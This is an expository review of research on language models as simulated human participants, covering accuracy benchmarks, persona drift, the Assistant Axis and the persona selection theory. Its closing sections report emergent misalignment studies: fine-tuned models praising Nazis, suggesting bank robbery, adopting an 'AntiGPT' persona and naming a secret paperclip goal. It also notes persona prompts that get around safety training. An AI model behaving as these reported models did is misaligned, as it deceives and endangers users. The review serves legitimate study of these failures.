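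2. The simulated answers don't reveal whether this is one of the failures.
3. To find out, the researcher has to collect human answers.
4. A researcher who has human answers doesn't need simulated ones.

Steps 1 and 2 are hard to dispute, given how many effects GPT-4 missed. Step 3 is too strong as a general rule. People trust a thermometer without checking each reading against a second thermometer, because they know how accurate it is and in what conditions. Researchers could come to trust simulated participants in the same way for some kinds of question, but they would first have to establish which kinds.

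Step 4 fails when human answers are scarce, because a few of them can correct a large number of simulated ones. van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, develop methods of this kind for experiments. The basic idea is easiest to see with a single average:

$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}f_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j-f_j)$$

Here f is the model's prediction for a person, N is the number of people it makes predictions for, and y is the real answer of each of n people chosen at random from the same population. Suppose the predictions for 10,000 people average 60 on some scale. The researcher questions 200 real people, whose answers average 52, while the model's predictions for them average 59. The model was 7 points too high on average, so the corrected estimate is 53. To estimate the effect of a treatment, the researcher makes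 this correction in both conditions of an experiment and subtracts the control estimate from the treatment estimate.

The corrected estimate is right on average however bad the model is, and good predictions make it more precise. If the predictions account for 36 per cent of the variation between people, 200 participants give about as much precision as 310 would without a model. Predictions from demographics alone would add little precision, because they barely beat guessing the most common answer in Park and colleagues' study of 1,052 Americans. Harding and colleagues' argument against replacing people therefore doesn't rule out using a model to recruit fewer of them.

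Schröder and colleagues add an argument about how models generalise:

1. Models learn from sequences of tokens, so they can be expected to handle new text that resembles their training text.
2. Two sentences can have almost the same wording and very different meanings.
3. People respond to the meaning.
4. A study is worth running only if it asks something new, which may be unlike anything in the training text.

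They conclude that there is no reason to expect humanlike answers in a new study. Models can learn more from text than step 1 implies, since predicting text well often requires tracking its meaning. GPT-4's success with unpublished experiments is also evidence that models can generalise to new studies, at least when these resemble old ones. But the argument implies a prediction, which Schröder and colleagues tested.

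They took 30 of the scenarios that Dillion and colleagues used and changed a few words, or sometimes a single letter, to alter the meaning. For example, "Person X cut the beard off of a local elder to shame ..." became "to shave him". They then had 374 Americans rate either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). With the new wording, people's average rating of the beard-cutting rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's rose from −3.90 to −3.82. Changing a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners into one to release rightfully convicted prisoners lowered people's average rating from 2.60 to −1.35 and the model's from 3.86 to 3.81.

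| | Average change after rewording | Correlation with people, original | Correlation with people, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.20 | | |
| GPT-3.5 (assistant) | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini (assistant) | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, from which Centaur was made | 1.18 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Centaur | 1.25 | 0.99 | 0.61 |

The near-perfect match on the original scenarios evidently depended on their wording. This is good evidence that the models weren't judging the acts for the reasons people do. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* calls the mistake of inferring shared reasons from matching judgments "interpreting alignment as explanation". Centaur did no better than Llama, so training it on millions of human choices hadn't solved the problem.

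The test doesn't show how often such failures happen, because Schröder and colleagues wrote the new scenarios to expose them. Some scenarios are also very odd, such as one about closing a lift door before "an elderly mosquito" can get in. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini are weak by current standards, so a newer assistant might well distinguish shaming from shaving. Researchers could check by running the same test, which is cheap enough to repeat for every new model.

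### Tests against known results

In *HumanStudy-Bench*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt twelve classic studies so that models could take part in them. The studies cover reasoning biases, bargaining and trust games, and social judgement. The researchers tested ten assistants with four kinds of prompt: one with no description of the participant, one telling the model to act as a human participant, one giving demographics, and one giving demographics and a life story. They analysed the simulated answers with the original studies' statistical methods.

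Their main score measures whether the human and simulated data support the same conclusion. If h is the probability that an effect exists given the human data, and a is the probability given the simulated data, the score is

$$\mathrm{PAS}=ha+(1-h)(1-a)$$

With h = 0.99 and a = 0.20, the score is about 0.21. The reported scores also penalise effects in the wrong direction. The best combination of model and prompt averaged 0.53. On a second score, which measures how well the sizes of effects match, the best combination reached 0.27, while a perfect replication with new human participants would reach about 0.93. The simulations did not reliably predict which effects are large in people and which are small, with correlations of at most 0.31.

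This looks inconsistent with the correlation of 0.85 that Hewitt and colleagues found. The most likely explanation is that in all their experiments Americans read something and answered survey questions, whereas the twelve studies include games and puzzles that have little in common. Hewitt and colleagues also used GPT-4, which is not one of the ten models.

A follow-up by the same team, *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026), scores simulations on 45 hypotheses that come from the twelve studies and are supported by later research on people. Where people showed an effect, half of the simulated results showed no effect or the opposite one. Of the simulated effects in the right direction, 54 per cent were less than half or more than twice the size of the human effect. In one study, students thought their peers were 1.71 points more comfortable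 with campus drinking than they were themselves, while the median simulated gap was 0.63 points.

The choice of hypotheses and averaging method greatly affected the results. GPT-5 Nano with no participant description scored 0.36 in the first paper and 0.52 in the second, and the best combination of model and prompt also differed. Small differences in these rankings therefore mean little, but both papers find that the simulations often fail. Many of the ten models are small and cheap, so the best current assistants might do better.

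*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) compared models with 522 people in a single experiment. Participants rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10, and some also saw an AI's verdict on each headline. People rated headlines that favoured their own side about 0.50 points higher than headlines that favoured the other side. The gap was 0.43 points for the assistant GPT-5.2, 0.18 for Gemma 2 9B and zero for Llama 3.2 3B.

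On a standard measure, the AI's verdict accounted for about 0.3 per cent of the variation in people's ratings, 0.2 per cent in GPT-5.2's and 16.8 per cent in Llama's. All three models got the direction of the effect right, but only GPT-5.2 got its size roughly right. The models ran at temperature 0, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether GPT-5.2 could reproduce the differences between people who share a description.

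Simulated participants can reproduce average effects but get the spread of responses wrong. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) simulated nine experiments on business decisions, such as how much stock to order. Assistants reproduced most of the effects, but the spread of their decisions was often wrong. Adjusting the sampling settings helped more consistently than asking the models to reason first.

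### When the model knows the experiment

In Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, people said which of three lines matched a fourth after several actors had given the same wrong answer. They gave the group's answer a little over a third of the time. Many textbooks describe the experiment, so a model that conforms may be responding to the group, reproducing the published result, or giving the answer that seems expected of a participant in this experiment.

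A 2026 rerun used three assistants to try to separate these possibilities. When the prompt presented the task as a routine exercise in perception, gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, never followed the group. When the prompt identified the task as a replication of the Asch conformity experiment, the model followed the group in 83 per cent of trials, sometimes writing down the correct answer and then overriding it. Two Llama models almost never conformed with either prompt. But when the prompt named the experiment and also included an instruction to be warm and cooperative, the larger Llama conformed in 46 per cent of trials with lines and only 4 per cent of trials with strings of invented symbols. It seems to have reproduced how people behave in this particular experiment more than a general tendency to conform.

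The word "conformity" in a prompt may act as an instruction to conform, which could also explain the 83 per cent. Naming the wrong experiment would help to distinguish this explanation from recognition. Few researchers name the experiment in their prompts, so the figure isn't an estimate of how often recognition spoils a result.

Liu and colleagues think the danger is small. The models in *HumanStudy-Bench* recognised most of the twelve studies and still failed to reproduce them, and disguising the tasks changed scores by at most 5.2 points. So recognising a study isn't enough to reproduce its result, but it may have helped in the cases where a model succeeded. The best ways to check a particular success are to use invented material, as in the Asch rerun, or experiments that were still unpublished when the model's training ended, as Hewitt and colleagues did.

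### Groups turned into types

A simulation can match a population's overall opinion and still badly misrepresent the groups in it. Suppose that 55 per cent of women and 45 per cent of men support a policy. If every simulated woman supports it and every simulated man opposes it, overall support in a sample with equal numbers of each is still correct, at 50 per cent. But the gap between women and men has grown from 10 percentage points to 100, and the simulation includes nobody who disagrees with most of their own group.

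In *Large language models cannot replace human participants because they cannot portray identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson tested this with 3,200 people from 16 demographic groups. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, the models misportrayed the groups and flattened the differences within them. In the *Nature* study, GPT-4's predictions were reasonably accurate across groups, but Bickley notes that they were somewhat more accurate for white people and Republicans.

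A diagnosis can flatten people in the same way. *The Average Patient* (November 2026) had 17 assistants answer psychiatric questionnaires as patients with a stated severity of illness. On the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, patients rate nine symptoms from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). A total of 9 could come from someone who has three symptoms nearly every day and no others, or from someone who has all nine on several days. The study therefore compared simulated patients only with real people who had the same total.

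These people varied 1.5 to 11 times as much as the simulated patients, depending on the model and questionnaire. Among those with PHQ-9 totals from 15 to 24, nearly every simulated patient had all eight symptoms other than suicidal thoughts, compared with only 47 to 62 per cent of real respondents. The models also did worse than people who were pretending. On a trauma questionnaire, students told to fake an injury for money answered "not at all" about 90 per cent as often as injured students with the same totals, while models playing injured students did so at most 37 per cent as often.

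This uniformity can make a bad diagnostic tool look good. A program that reports every symptom in every patient would be almost perfect on patients who have every symptom. When the models acted out the symptoms of real people in interviews, such a program was correct on 81 per cent of symptoms, compared with 97 per cent for a proper assessment. Using real symptom profiles also restored between half and two-thirds of the missing variation, much more than adding a biography or telling the model that people differ.

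### Choosing the prompt that works

To run any simulation, a researcher must choose the model, the participant description, the temperature and the wording of the instructions. In *HumanStudy-Bench*, changing how the prompt described the participant could move a score by more than 32 points out of 100. Rewording the prompt without changing its content moved it by up to 8.8 points. A researcher who tries many versions and reports only the one that fits their hypothesis can find support for a wide range of conclusions, perhaps without meaning to.

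Suppose a treatment has no effect, but each version of the prompt has a 5 per cent chance of showing one. With twenty independent versions, the chance that at least one shows an effect is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. Psychologists have the same problem when they try many analyses of one data set, but researchers using simulated participants can also generate a new sample every few minutes.

Researchers also choose how many participants to simulate. A difference of 0.05 standard deviations is far too small to detect with 100 people in each group, but highly significant with 10,000 simulated people in each. Liu and colleagues therefore used the same number of participants as each original study.

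Tuning a prompt to match human results is legitimate if the researcher then tests it on other results. A prompt chosen because it works on the twelve studies, for example, needs testing on a thirteenth. This is especially important for *HumanStudy-Bench*, which invites researchers to search for the best prompt. The same change to a prompt can help with some results and hurt with others. In the follow-up, adding life stories improved agreement with people on 15 of the 45 hypotheses and worsened it on 11. Schröder and colleagues recommend recording every prompt, model version and setting, and checking whether the conclusion survives changes to them. Even then, as Bickley points out, a company can alter or withdraw its model and make the study impossible to repeat.

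### How much of this is the assistant's fault

Almost all of these failures were found in assistants. Defenders of base models can reasonably reply that the researchers tested the wrong kind of model, since post-training narrows a model's answers and makes it favour answers that raters like. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024) describe an extreme case, which they call the "correct answer" effect, in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*. They ran 14 psychology studies on an early post-trained version of GPT-3.5 and couldn't analyse six of them because the model gave nearly the same answer in every run, even to questions about politics and moral philosophy.

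The rewording test also gives the reply some support. Llama and Centaur changed their ratings more than the two OpenAI assistants did. Llama and Centaur weren't made to be assistants, if Schröder and colleagues used the same version of Llama that Centaur came from. The models differ in other ways too, so this is only a hint. *The Average Patient* leaves open how post-training affects its patients, and *HumanStudy-Bench* has no results for base models. The obvious next step would be to run both on base models and the assistants made from them.

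Further training on human answers also helps. A model with 14 billion parameters was trained on 2.9 million responses from 210 social science experiments. In studies left out of the training, its distributions of answers were 26 per cent closer to people's than those of the model it started from.

Using a base model instead of an assistant would mostly help with the spread of answers. Base models are also trained on text about Asch's experiments, and researchers can choose their prompts just as freely. Harding and colleagues' argument applies to both kinds of model, because a model's answers to a new question don't themselves show whether they are accurate.

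### Trying out a study before recruiting people

Simulated participants are most useful when a mistake would do little harm and the final conclusions will come from tests on people. Stanford University (2025) lists testing assumptions, running pilot studies and estimating sample sizes among their uses. A researcher with fifty possible vaccination messages could use a model to choose the ten most promising and test only those on people. Hewitt and colleagues' results support this use for American survey experiments, and Bickley reports that combining the model's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone. Someone could also use a model to choose the messages most likely to discourage vaccination.

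Estimating sample sizes from a model's predictions is riskier. The number of participants a study needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so a researcher who expects an effect twice the real size will recruit a quarter of the people needed. A study planned to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect would then have about a 29 per cent chance. Halving the predicted effect would be a sensible correction for experiments like those in the *Nature* study, but not for experiments in which models exaggerate some effects and understate others.

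Simulated participants can help researchers find badly worded questions even if they don't accurately predict people's answers. *UnexpectedParrots* (Hazra, Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that gives a draft study to 50 simulated participants and reads the reasoning that an open reasoning model writes before each answer. One draft asked people how often they had encountered online content made or altered with AI in the past month. A simulated participant who knew little about AI answered "Rarely", reasoning that they might not be good at spotting it, and one who knew a lot answered "Often" because they would notice it more. The question therefore measured both how much AI content people had seen and how well they could recognise it. The program suggested asking about content that people believed was made with AI.

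Simulated participants don't have to resemble real people to reveal problems in a draft study. A question with two reasonable readings needs rewriting whether a person or a simulation noticed them. Hazra and colleagues found that the program produced more criticisms that were both new and useful than small pilots with people did, at a similar or lower cost, and twelve researchers who tried it on their own studies found it useful. It can still miss a misunderstanding that only real participants would have, so a draft that passes should be tested on a few people before the full study.

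## Whether a simulated character stays the same

Researchers who ask a simulated participant more than one question need the same participant to answer each time. They use "stability" for at least four versions of this requirement, and a character can meet one without meeting the others.

| What changes | What should stay the same |
|---|---|
| Nothing, except that the model answers again | The answer |
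| The wording of a question, or the order of the questions | The answer |
| The length of the conversation | The character's beliefs and way of speaking |
| The situation, such as a game for money instead of a questionnaire | The traits that guide what the character does |

Each of these is different from accuracy. Suppose a real nurse would answer 3 on a five-point scale. A simulated nurse who answers 5 in every run is stable but always two points too high. Another answers 1 in half of the runs and 5 in the rest, so every answer is wrong, but averaging many runs gives the correct 3. Averaging does not correct the first nurse's error, however many runs are used.

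A simulated character doesn't need to be perfectly stable, since the people in Park and colleagues' study matched their own earlier answers only 79.5 per cent of the time after two weeks. When a description is short, some variation between runs also comes from the model simulating different people who fit it.

### Asking again and asking differently

Repeating a question is the easiest test of consistency to pass. At temperature 0, a model given the same text should choose the same answer every time, whichever character it is playing. *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) used a temperature of 1 and gave 500 fixed simulated respondents the same questionnaires twice. Even at that temperature, differences between the two sittings reflect only random sampling, whereas a person who answers again after two weeks may also have changed in the meantime.

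A harder test is to change something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of a questionnaire's statements. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues did this in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* with a test called PERSIST, collecting over two million responses from 25 open post-trained models. The models rated 71 statements from two personality questionnaires on a scale from 1 to 5. The statements came one at a time, with earlier statements and ratings still in context. The researchers repeated this in 250 random orders at temperature 0, so any differences came from the order.

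Changing only the order of the questions could shift a model's measured personality considerably. Larger models varied less, but even those with over 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3. A model that answers 4 in nine orders out of ten and 5 in the tenth has a standard deviation of 0.3. Tosato and colleagues suggest that current models lack the foundations for consistent behaviour, but that seems too strong a conclusion to draw from variation of this size in the largest models. Their human figures are published averages, so the study can't show how much one person's answers would change over 250 orders.

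Reasoning before answering made most models' answers vary more, because the models wrote different justifications in different runs. It also generally made them more confident in each answer, so a researcher can't rely on a model's confidence to detect the variation. Keeping earlier answers in the context made answers vary more for models with under 50 billion parameters, but less for the four larger ones.

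Researchers often have to keep those earlier answers, because the relationships between a participant's answers depend on them. Randomizing the question order for each simulated participant would at least stop one order from biasing the whole sample.

### Long conversations

*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) tested whether characters stay the same over conversations of more than 100 rounds. Seven post-trained models played eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000. Some conversations were interviews about the character, and others were ordinary requests, such as one for a shortbread recipe. The researchers cut each conversation off at several points and asked the same test questions at each, to compare the character's early and late answers.

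The characters became less distinct in both kinds of conversation, and did so faster when users made ordinary requests. Their personality scores moved away from each character's reference scores and towards those of the same model with no character assigned. The number of word patterns that distinguished a character's answers from the default model's fell by 41 per cent. When asked a question about hurting someone, Gemma 3, playing Lestat, at first talked about pressure points, but after 102 rounds it refused as an assistant would.

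Larger models lost less of the character, but even the largest lost a measurable amount. The conversations all fitted within the models' context windows, so the models still had the description of the character. The conversations were longer than 99.99 per cent of the real chats in WildChat, so models should lose less of the character in a short interview.

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes one proposed cause of drift, attention decay. As the conversation grows, the original description has less influence relative to the text that follows it. In an interview, the character's own answers may act as reminders of who is speaking. *ANIMASK* (2026) fits this explanation. When models played characters through whole stories with an explicit description, their scores for the character's knowledge, relationships and traits averaged between 87 and 96 out of 100 and typically didn't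 decline. Without the description, the models first inferred the character from the story so far, then drifted away from that character.

Whether a character appears to stay the same also depends on how it is measured. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) had seven post-trained models play people with different levels of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in 18-turn conversations. Characters with severe symptoms rated themselves 28.2 out of 36 at turn 6 and 28.4 at turn 18. Over the same period, other models' ratings of the symptoms visible in the conversation fell from 17.5 to 14.0.

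The self-ratings may have stayed level because the model could still consult the description when answering the questionnaire. A researcher who checked only those answers would have missed the decline. But the lower ratings don't prove that the character faded, because the conversation may have moved on to subjects where symptoms don't show, as *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026) also warns. Asking the same test questions early and late in the conversation, as Luz de Araujo and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

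### From one situation to another

Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024), in *Stick to your Role!*, had models play 60 of Tolkien's characters, chat briefly about a subject such as chess or grammar, and then answer a questionnaire about values. If the simulated characters are stable, and Gandalf values tradition more than another character after talking about chess, he should also do so after talking about grammar. The researchers measured this by correlating the characters' rankings after different subjects.

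The best model, a post-trained version of Mixtral, had a correlation of 0.43. The figure for real people was 0.57 for children followed from age 10 to 12 and 0.66 for adults followed from 20 to 28. The characters' rankings therefore changed more over a conversation about chess than the adults' rankings did over eight years. When the conversation grew from 3 messages to 43, the correlation fell to about 0.16, although each character's own order of priorities stayed fairly steady. The characters were drifting towards the same set of values. In a simulated population, each participant could therefore look consistent while the differences between participants disappeared.

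These models are old, but a later study found a similar gap between what characters say and do. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 post-trained models personality questionnaires and then behavioural tests, including a card game that measures risk-taking. Telling a model to be agreeable greatly raised its agreeableness score but barely affected how often it gave in when a user disagreed with it about a moral dilemma. Only about 24 per cent of the relationships between traits and behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52 per cent went in the direction found in people, which is about what chance would produce.

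The largest Qwen model did better, at 82 per cent, so the problem may shrink in more capable models. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) also found a close match between simulated users' self-descriptions and their behaviour, with correlations from 0.74 to 0.92. Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of behaviour, since a card game has little in common with the wording of a personality questionnaire. Researchers who want to simulate a behaviour should test that behaviour, because convincing questionnaire answers don't guarantee that the character will act in line with them.

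### The persona and the model underneath

Two models given the same description may also produce different characters. Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, measured this on a simulated social network. They rotated personas from Moltbook, a real social network for AI agents, among five open models. The paper calls these "base models" in the sense that they underlie the personas, but the models were post-trained.

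With two models on the network, the choice of model explained 10.2 per cent of the variation in how many comments a participant's posts attracted, and the persona explained 8.6 per cent. With four models, the figures were 31.7 and 5.6 per cent. The same persona received 8.9 comments per post when Magistral Small wrote for it and 11.5 when gpt-oss-20b did. A simulation that used only one of these models would not show that the model was affecting a persona's popularity.

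A classifier could also identify the model from a participant's choice of words 92 per cent of the time, and the persona 33 per cent of the time. The comparison understates how much the personas affected word choice, because the classifier chose from dozens of personas but at most five models. Its 33 per cent was 14 times what guessing would achieve.

Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues found almost the opposite. In their study, the assigned level of ADHD accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in self-ratings and the choice of model for 0.3 per cent. But their personas ranged from almost no symptoms to severe ones, and the questionnaire measured those same symptoms. Roytburg and Ippolito's personas consisted of a short biography and a few old posts, and the participants wrote freely. A persona's share of the variation therefore depends on how much the personas differ and how directly the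 task measures that difference, so neither figure is a general measure of how strongly personas influence a model's responses.

### The Assistant Axis

Lestat and the other fading characters moved towards the default assistant, which raises the question of how a model represents that assistant internally. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied this in post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. As a network processes each token, its layers produce long lists of numbers called activations. Each list is a vector, which marks a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The researchers located characters in this space as follows:

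1. They listed 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, with five different prompts for each.
2. The model answered 240 questions with each prompt, giving 1,200 answers per role, and a judge model removed those that didn't show the role.
3. The researchers averaged the activations in a middle layer over the remaining answers to get a vector for each role.
4. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most.

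The main direction ran from characters such as bards, ghosts and hermits to evaluators, reviewers and consultants, and the roles lined up along it in nearly the same way in all three models. The average for the model's ordinary answers lay almost at the consultants' end. Lu and colleagues therefore define the Assistant Axis as the difference between the assistant and the average role:

$$v=\bar h_{\text{assistant}}-\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\bar h_r$$

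Here the first term is the average activation vector when the model answers as itself, and the second is the average of the vectors for R roles. Projecting a reply's activations onto v gives a single number that measures how much the model resembles its usual assistant character.

Moving a model's activations along the assistant axis changes the character. When told to act as a debugger, Qwen normally gave its name as Qwen. When the researchers pushed its activations away from the assistant, it called itself Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. When they pushed further, it said it prayed to the god of the code. This is good evidence that the axis helps control which character appears, and doesn't merely reflect it.

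To find out which conversations cause drift, Lu and colleagues had other models play users for up to 15 turns. Helping with coding and writing kept the models near the assistant's end. Conversations with emotionally troubled users, or about the AI's own nature, moved them away from it. *ContextEcho* (2026), however, tested 23 models in much longer coding sessions and found that some drifted almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all.

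The user's latest message predicted where the next reply would fall on the axis much better than it predicted the change from the previous reply, which suggests that "drift" is less gradual than the word implies. In one conversation, Qwen began as a broker of illegal financial information, and practical questions gradually brought the assistant back. *Where is the Mind?* describes a small experiment, also with Qwen, which suggests that the assistant's region is active only while the model writes its own replies. During the user's turn, the same axis seems to represent the user.

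Lu and colleagues' remedy, activation capping, stops the model from moving too far from the assistant. If v has length 1 and τ is the lowest projection allowed, the rule for the activations h is

$$h\leftarrow h-v\,\min(h\cdot v-\tau,\,0)$$

If τ is 5, capping raises a projection of 3 to 5 and leaves a projection of 7 unchanged. Capping several layers at once reduced harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent on prompts that use a persona to get around safety training, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. In one staged conversation, Llama without capping endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind, but with capping it identified the user's suicidal thoughts as a sign of serious distress.

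Capping would be wrong for a simulated participant, because it keeps the model close to the assistant character when the researcher wants it to stay in a different one. A version for research would have to keep the model close to the participant's own vector.

### Training for consistency

Developers can also train a model to keep to a character. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, worked with simulated patients, students and chat partners. One common failure was a depressed patient who became cheerful after a few turns with a therapist. Their main measure is the share of a character's lines that fit the description:

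$$C=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}J(P,r_t)$$

P is the description, r_t is the character's line at turn t, and J is 1 if a judge model finds the line consistent with the description and 0 otherwise. A separate measure checks for contradictions between lines. As a chat partner, a post-trained Llama model with 8 billion parameters rarely contradicted itself, scoring 0.99, but often departed from its description, scoring 0.62.

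In multi-turn reinforcement learning, the model holds whole conversations and receives a reward for each consistent line. This raised the Llama model's scores for matching the character description by 58.5 per cent for chat partners, 37.6 per cent for patients and 20.6 per cent for students. The researchers reported these gains on the same measure that the training rewarded, which makes large improvements easier to achieve, but human ratings of a small number of conversations also improved.

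However, the method treats any departure from the character's description as a mistake. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that people change their minds and that the reward may penalise justified changes. For example, a simulated patient who never feels better can't be used to test whether a therapy works. A better reward would distinguish a patient who recovers for a reason from one who recovers because the model has returned to its default cheerful tone.

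### What is known about base models

Most of these experiments used only post-trained models, but Han and colleagues compared six small base models with their post-trained versions. They gave each model the same two questionnaires 27 times, with different prompts, temperatures and random draws. Post-training reduced the variation by 40 per cent on one questionnaire and 45 per cent on the other. The prompts didn't assign a character, so a base model could reasonably write a different person each time, and the result doesn't show that its characters are unstable.

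Kovač and colleagues' study is more relevant because it included base models among those playing assigned characters. When the characters were 50 real people instead of Tolkien's, the base model Qwen-72B scored 0.46 for keeping them in the same order, close to the best post-trained model's 0.50. Other base models did badly, and post-training had no consistent effect on this measure. All the models received instructions such as "You are Gandalf", which suit an assistant better than a base model.

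Lu and colleagues also found signs of the Assistant Axis in base models. When the base version of Gemma processed the post-trained version's role-play, the main directions in the two models were nearly identical, though this is partly to be expected because both had processed the same text. Lu and colleagues also used the axis from post-trained models to steer base versions of Gemma and Llama while the base models completed the phrase "My job is to". Steering towards the assistant produced more completions describing therapists and consultants and fewer describing people with a religious purpose. The assistant therefore seems to build on helpful human characters that the base model already had. These experiments did not test how long a base model keeps to any of those characters.

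PERSIST, the hundred-round conversations and the consistency training have no results for base models. Base models can't reliably write a rating, so *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) uses the probabilities the model assigns to the possible ratings instead. The same method would work at any point in a long conversation. Kang and colleagues expect base models to lose some of a speaker's internal state over long texts, but a base model hasn't been trained to return to one assistant. If it lost track of a simulated nurse, it would presumably continue as whichever speaker the recent text made most likely. To test this, researchers could start a base model with a long life story, give it a hundred rounds of ordinary conversation and measure its answers along the way.

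## The assistant as one of the simulated characters

Lu and colleagues' results from base models fit a general theory that Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, call the persona selection model. According to the theory, a network learns to simulate many characters during pre-training, the next-token training that produces a base model. These include real people, fictional characters, and real and imaginary AIs. Post-training then selects and refines one character, the assistant, whose traits largely determine the answers users get. The theory extends the simulator view to post-trained models, although Shanahan and colleagues doubted that the view still applied to them.

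Some of the evidence comes from odd remarks by assistants. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" when explaining why humans crave sugar. A Claude model that ran a vending machine business told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. When Marks and colleagues began a reply for Claude Opus 4 with a thought about hiding its secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips. Post-training is very unlikely to have rewarded this goal, but it is common among AIs in stories about AI takeover. The reply shows that the model draws on such stories, but it isn't evidence that the model has a secret goal, because the prompt presupposed one.

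### What a training example implies

The theory comes with a rule for predicting the effects of training. If developers train a model to give output y to input x, they should ask, "What sort of character would say y in response to x?" Training should make the assistant more like that character. In the notation used earlier for inferring a speaker, the rule is

$$p(z\mid x,y)\propto p(y\mid x,z)\,p(z)$$

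where p(z) is the probability of character z before training and p(y | x, z) is the chance that this character would answer x with y.

Suppose a user asks for code, and the response in the training example contains a security hole. The table gives invented probabilities for three characters who might have written that response.

| Character | Probability before training | Chance of writing such code unasked | Probability after one example | Probability after two |
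|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful and honest | 98% | 1% | 57% | 3% |
| Careless | 1.5% | 30% | 26% | 42% |
| Malicious | 0.5% | 60% | 17% | 55% |

Careless programmers start out three times as probable as malicious ones, but each example doubles the odds of a malicious programmer relative to a careless one. If the user had asked for insecure code to show a class, all three characters would probably have written it, so the example would not have changed their relative odds.

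Marks and colleagues think the claim that fine-tuning simply updates probabilities over characters is somewhat too strong for the evidence.

### Insecure code and bad advice

In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning the assistant GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code. Each answer contained a security hole that the user hadn't asked for and the answer didn't mention. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code.

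The original experiment had two controls. One paired the same requests with secure code, and the other kept the insecure code but had users ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither made the model broadly misaligned in the original tests. The second control is more informative because its answers were the same as in the main experiment and only the reason for writing them differed.

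Training on bad advice has the same effect as training on bad code. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, along with right and wrong answers. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on these and tested them with 44 prompts on other subjects. When someone asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Only the wrong answers caused misalignment, and they did so in every field.

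A version of GPT-4o without safety training was affected about as much, so the loss of safety training doesn't fully explain the effect. The effect also appeared when Wang and colleagues trained the reasoning model o3-mini using only a score that was higher for wrong answers. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes took on another character, such as a "bad boy persona" or one called AntiGPT. This is good behavioural evidence for the theory, since nothing in that training mentioned such characters.

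Still, the theory explained emergent misalignment after the fact. If the model had stayed well behaved, the theory's supporters could have said that most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious. Malice comes out as more likely in the worked example because of the probabilities chosen for it, and nobody has measured the real probabilities.

The rule is also hard to apply to a result in *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025). Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an assistant, on answers that expressed unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, and the model became misaligned. Training on popular tastes did not have this effect. They suggest that the model perceived malign intent in the unpopular tastes. They may be right, but few people asked to imagine someone who likes out-of-tune recorder solos would have predicted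 a malicious character.

### Bird names and biographies

The rule works better when the connection between traits is obvious. Marks and colleagues describe a model that researchers trained to use archaic names for birds. It began to answer other questions as if it were in the nineteenth century. For example, it gave the number of American states as 38, which was correct only from 1876 to 1889. Someone who uses those names is more likely to have lived then, so the rule predicts the change. This is encouraging for attempts to create historical participants by fine-tuning a modern model on period prose, because old vocabulary can evidently bring some old beliefs with it, though the fine-tuning doesn't remove what the network learned about later years.

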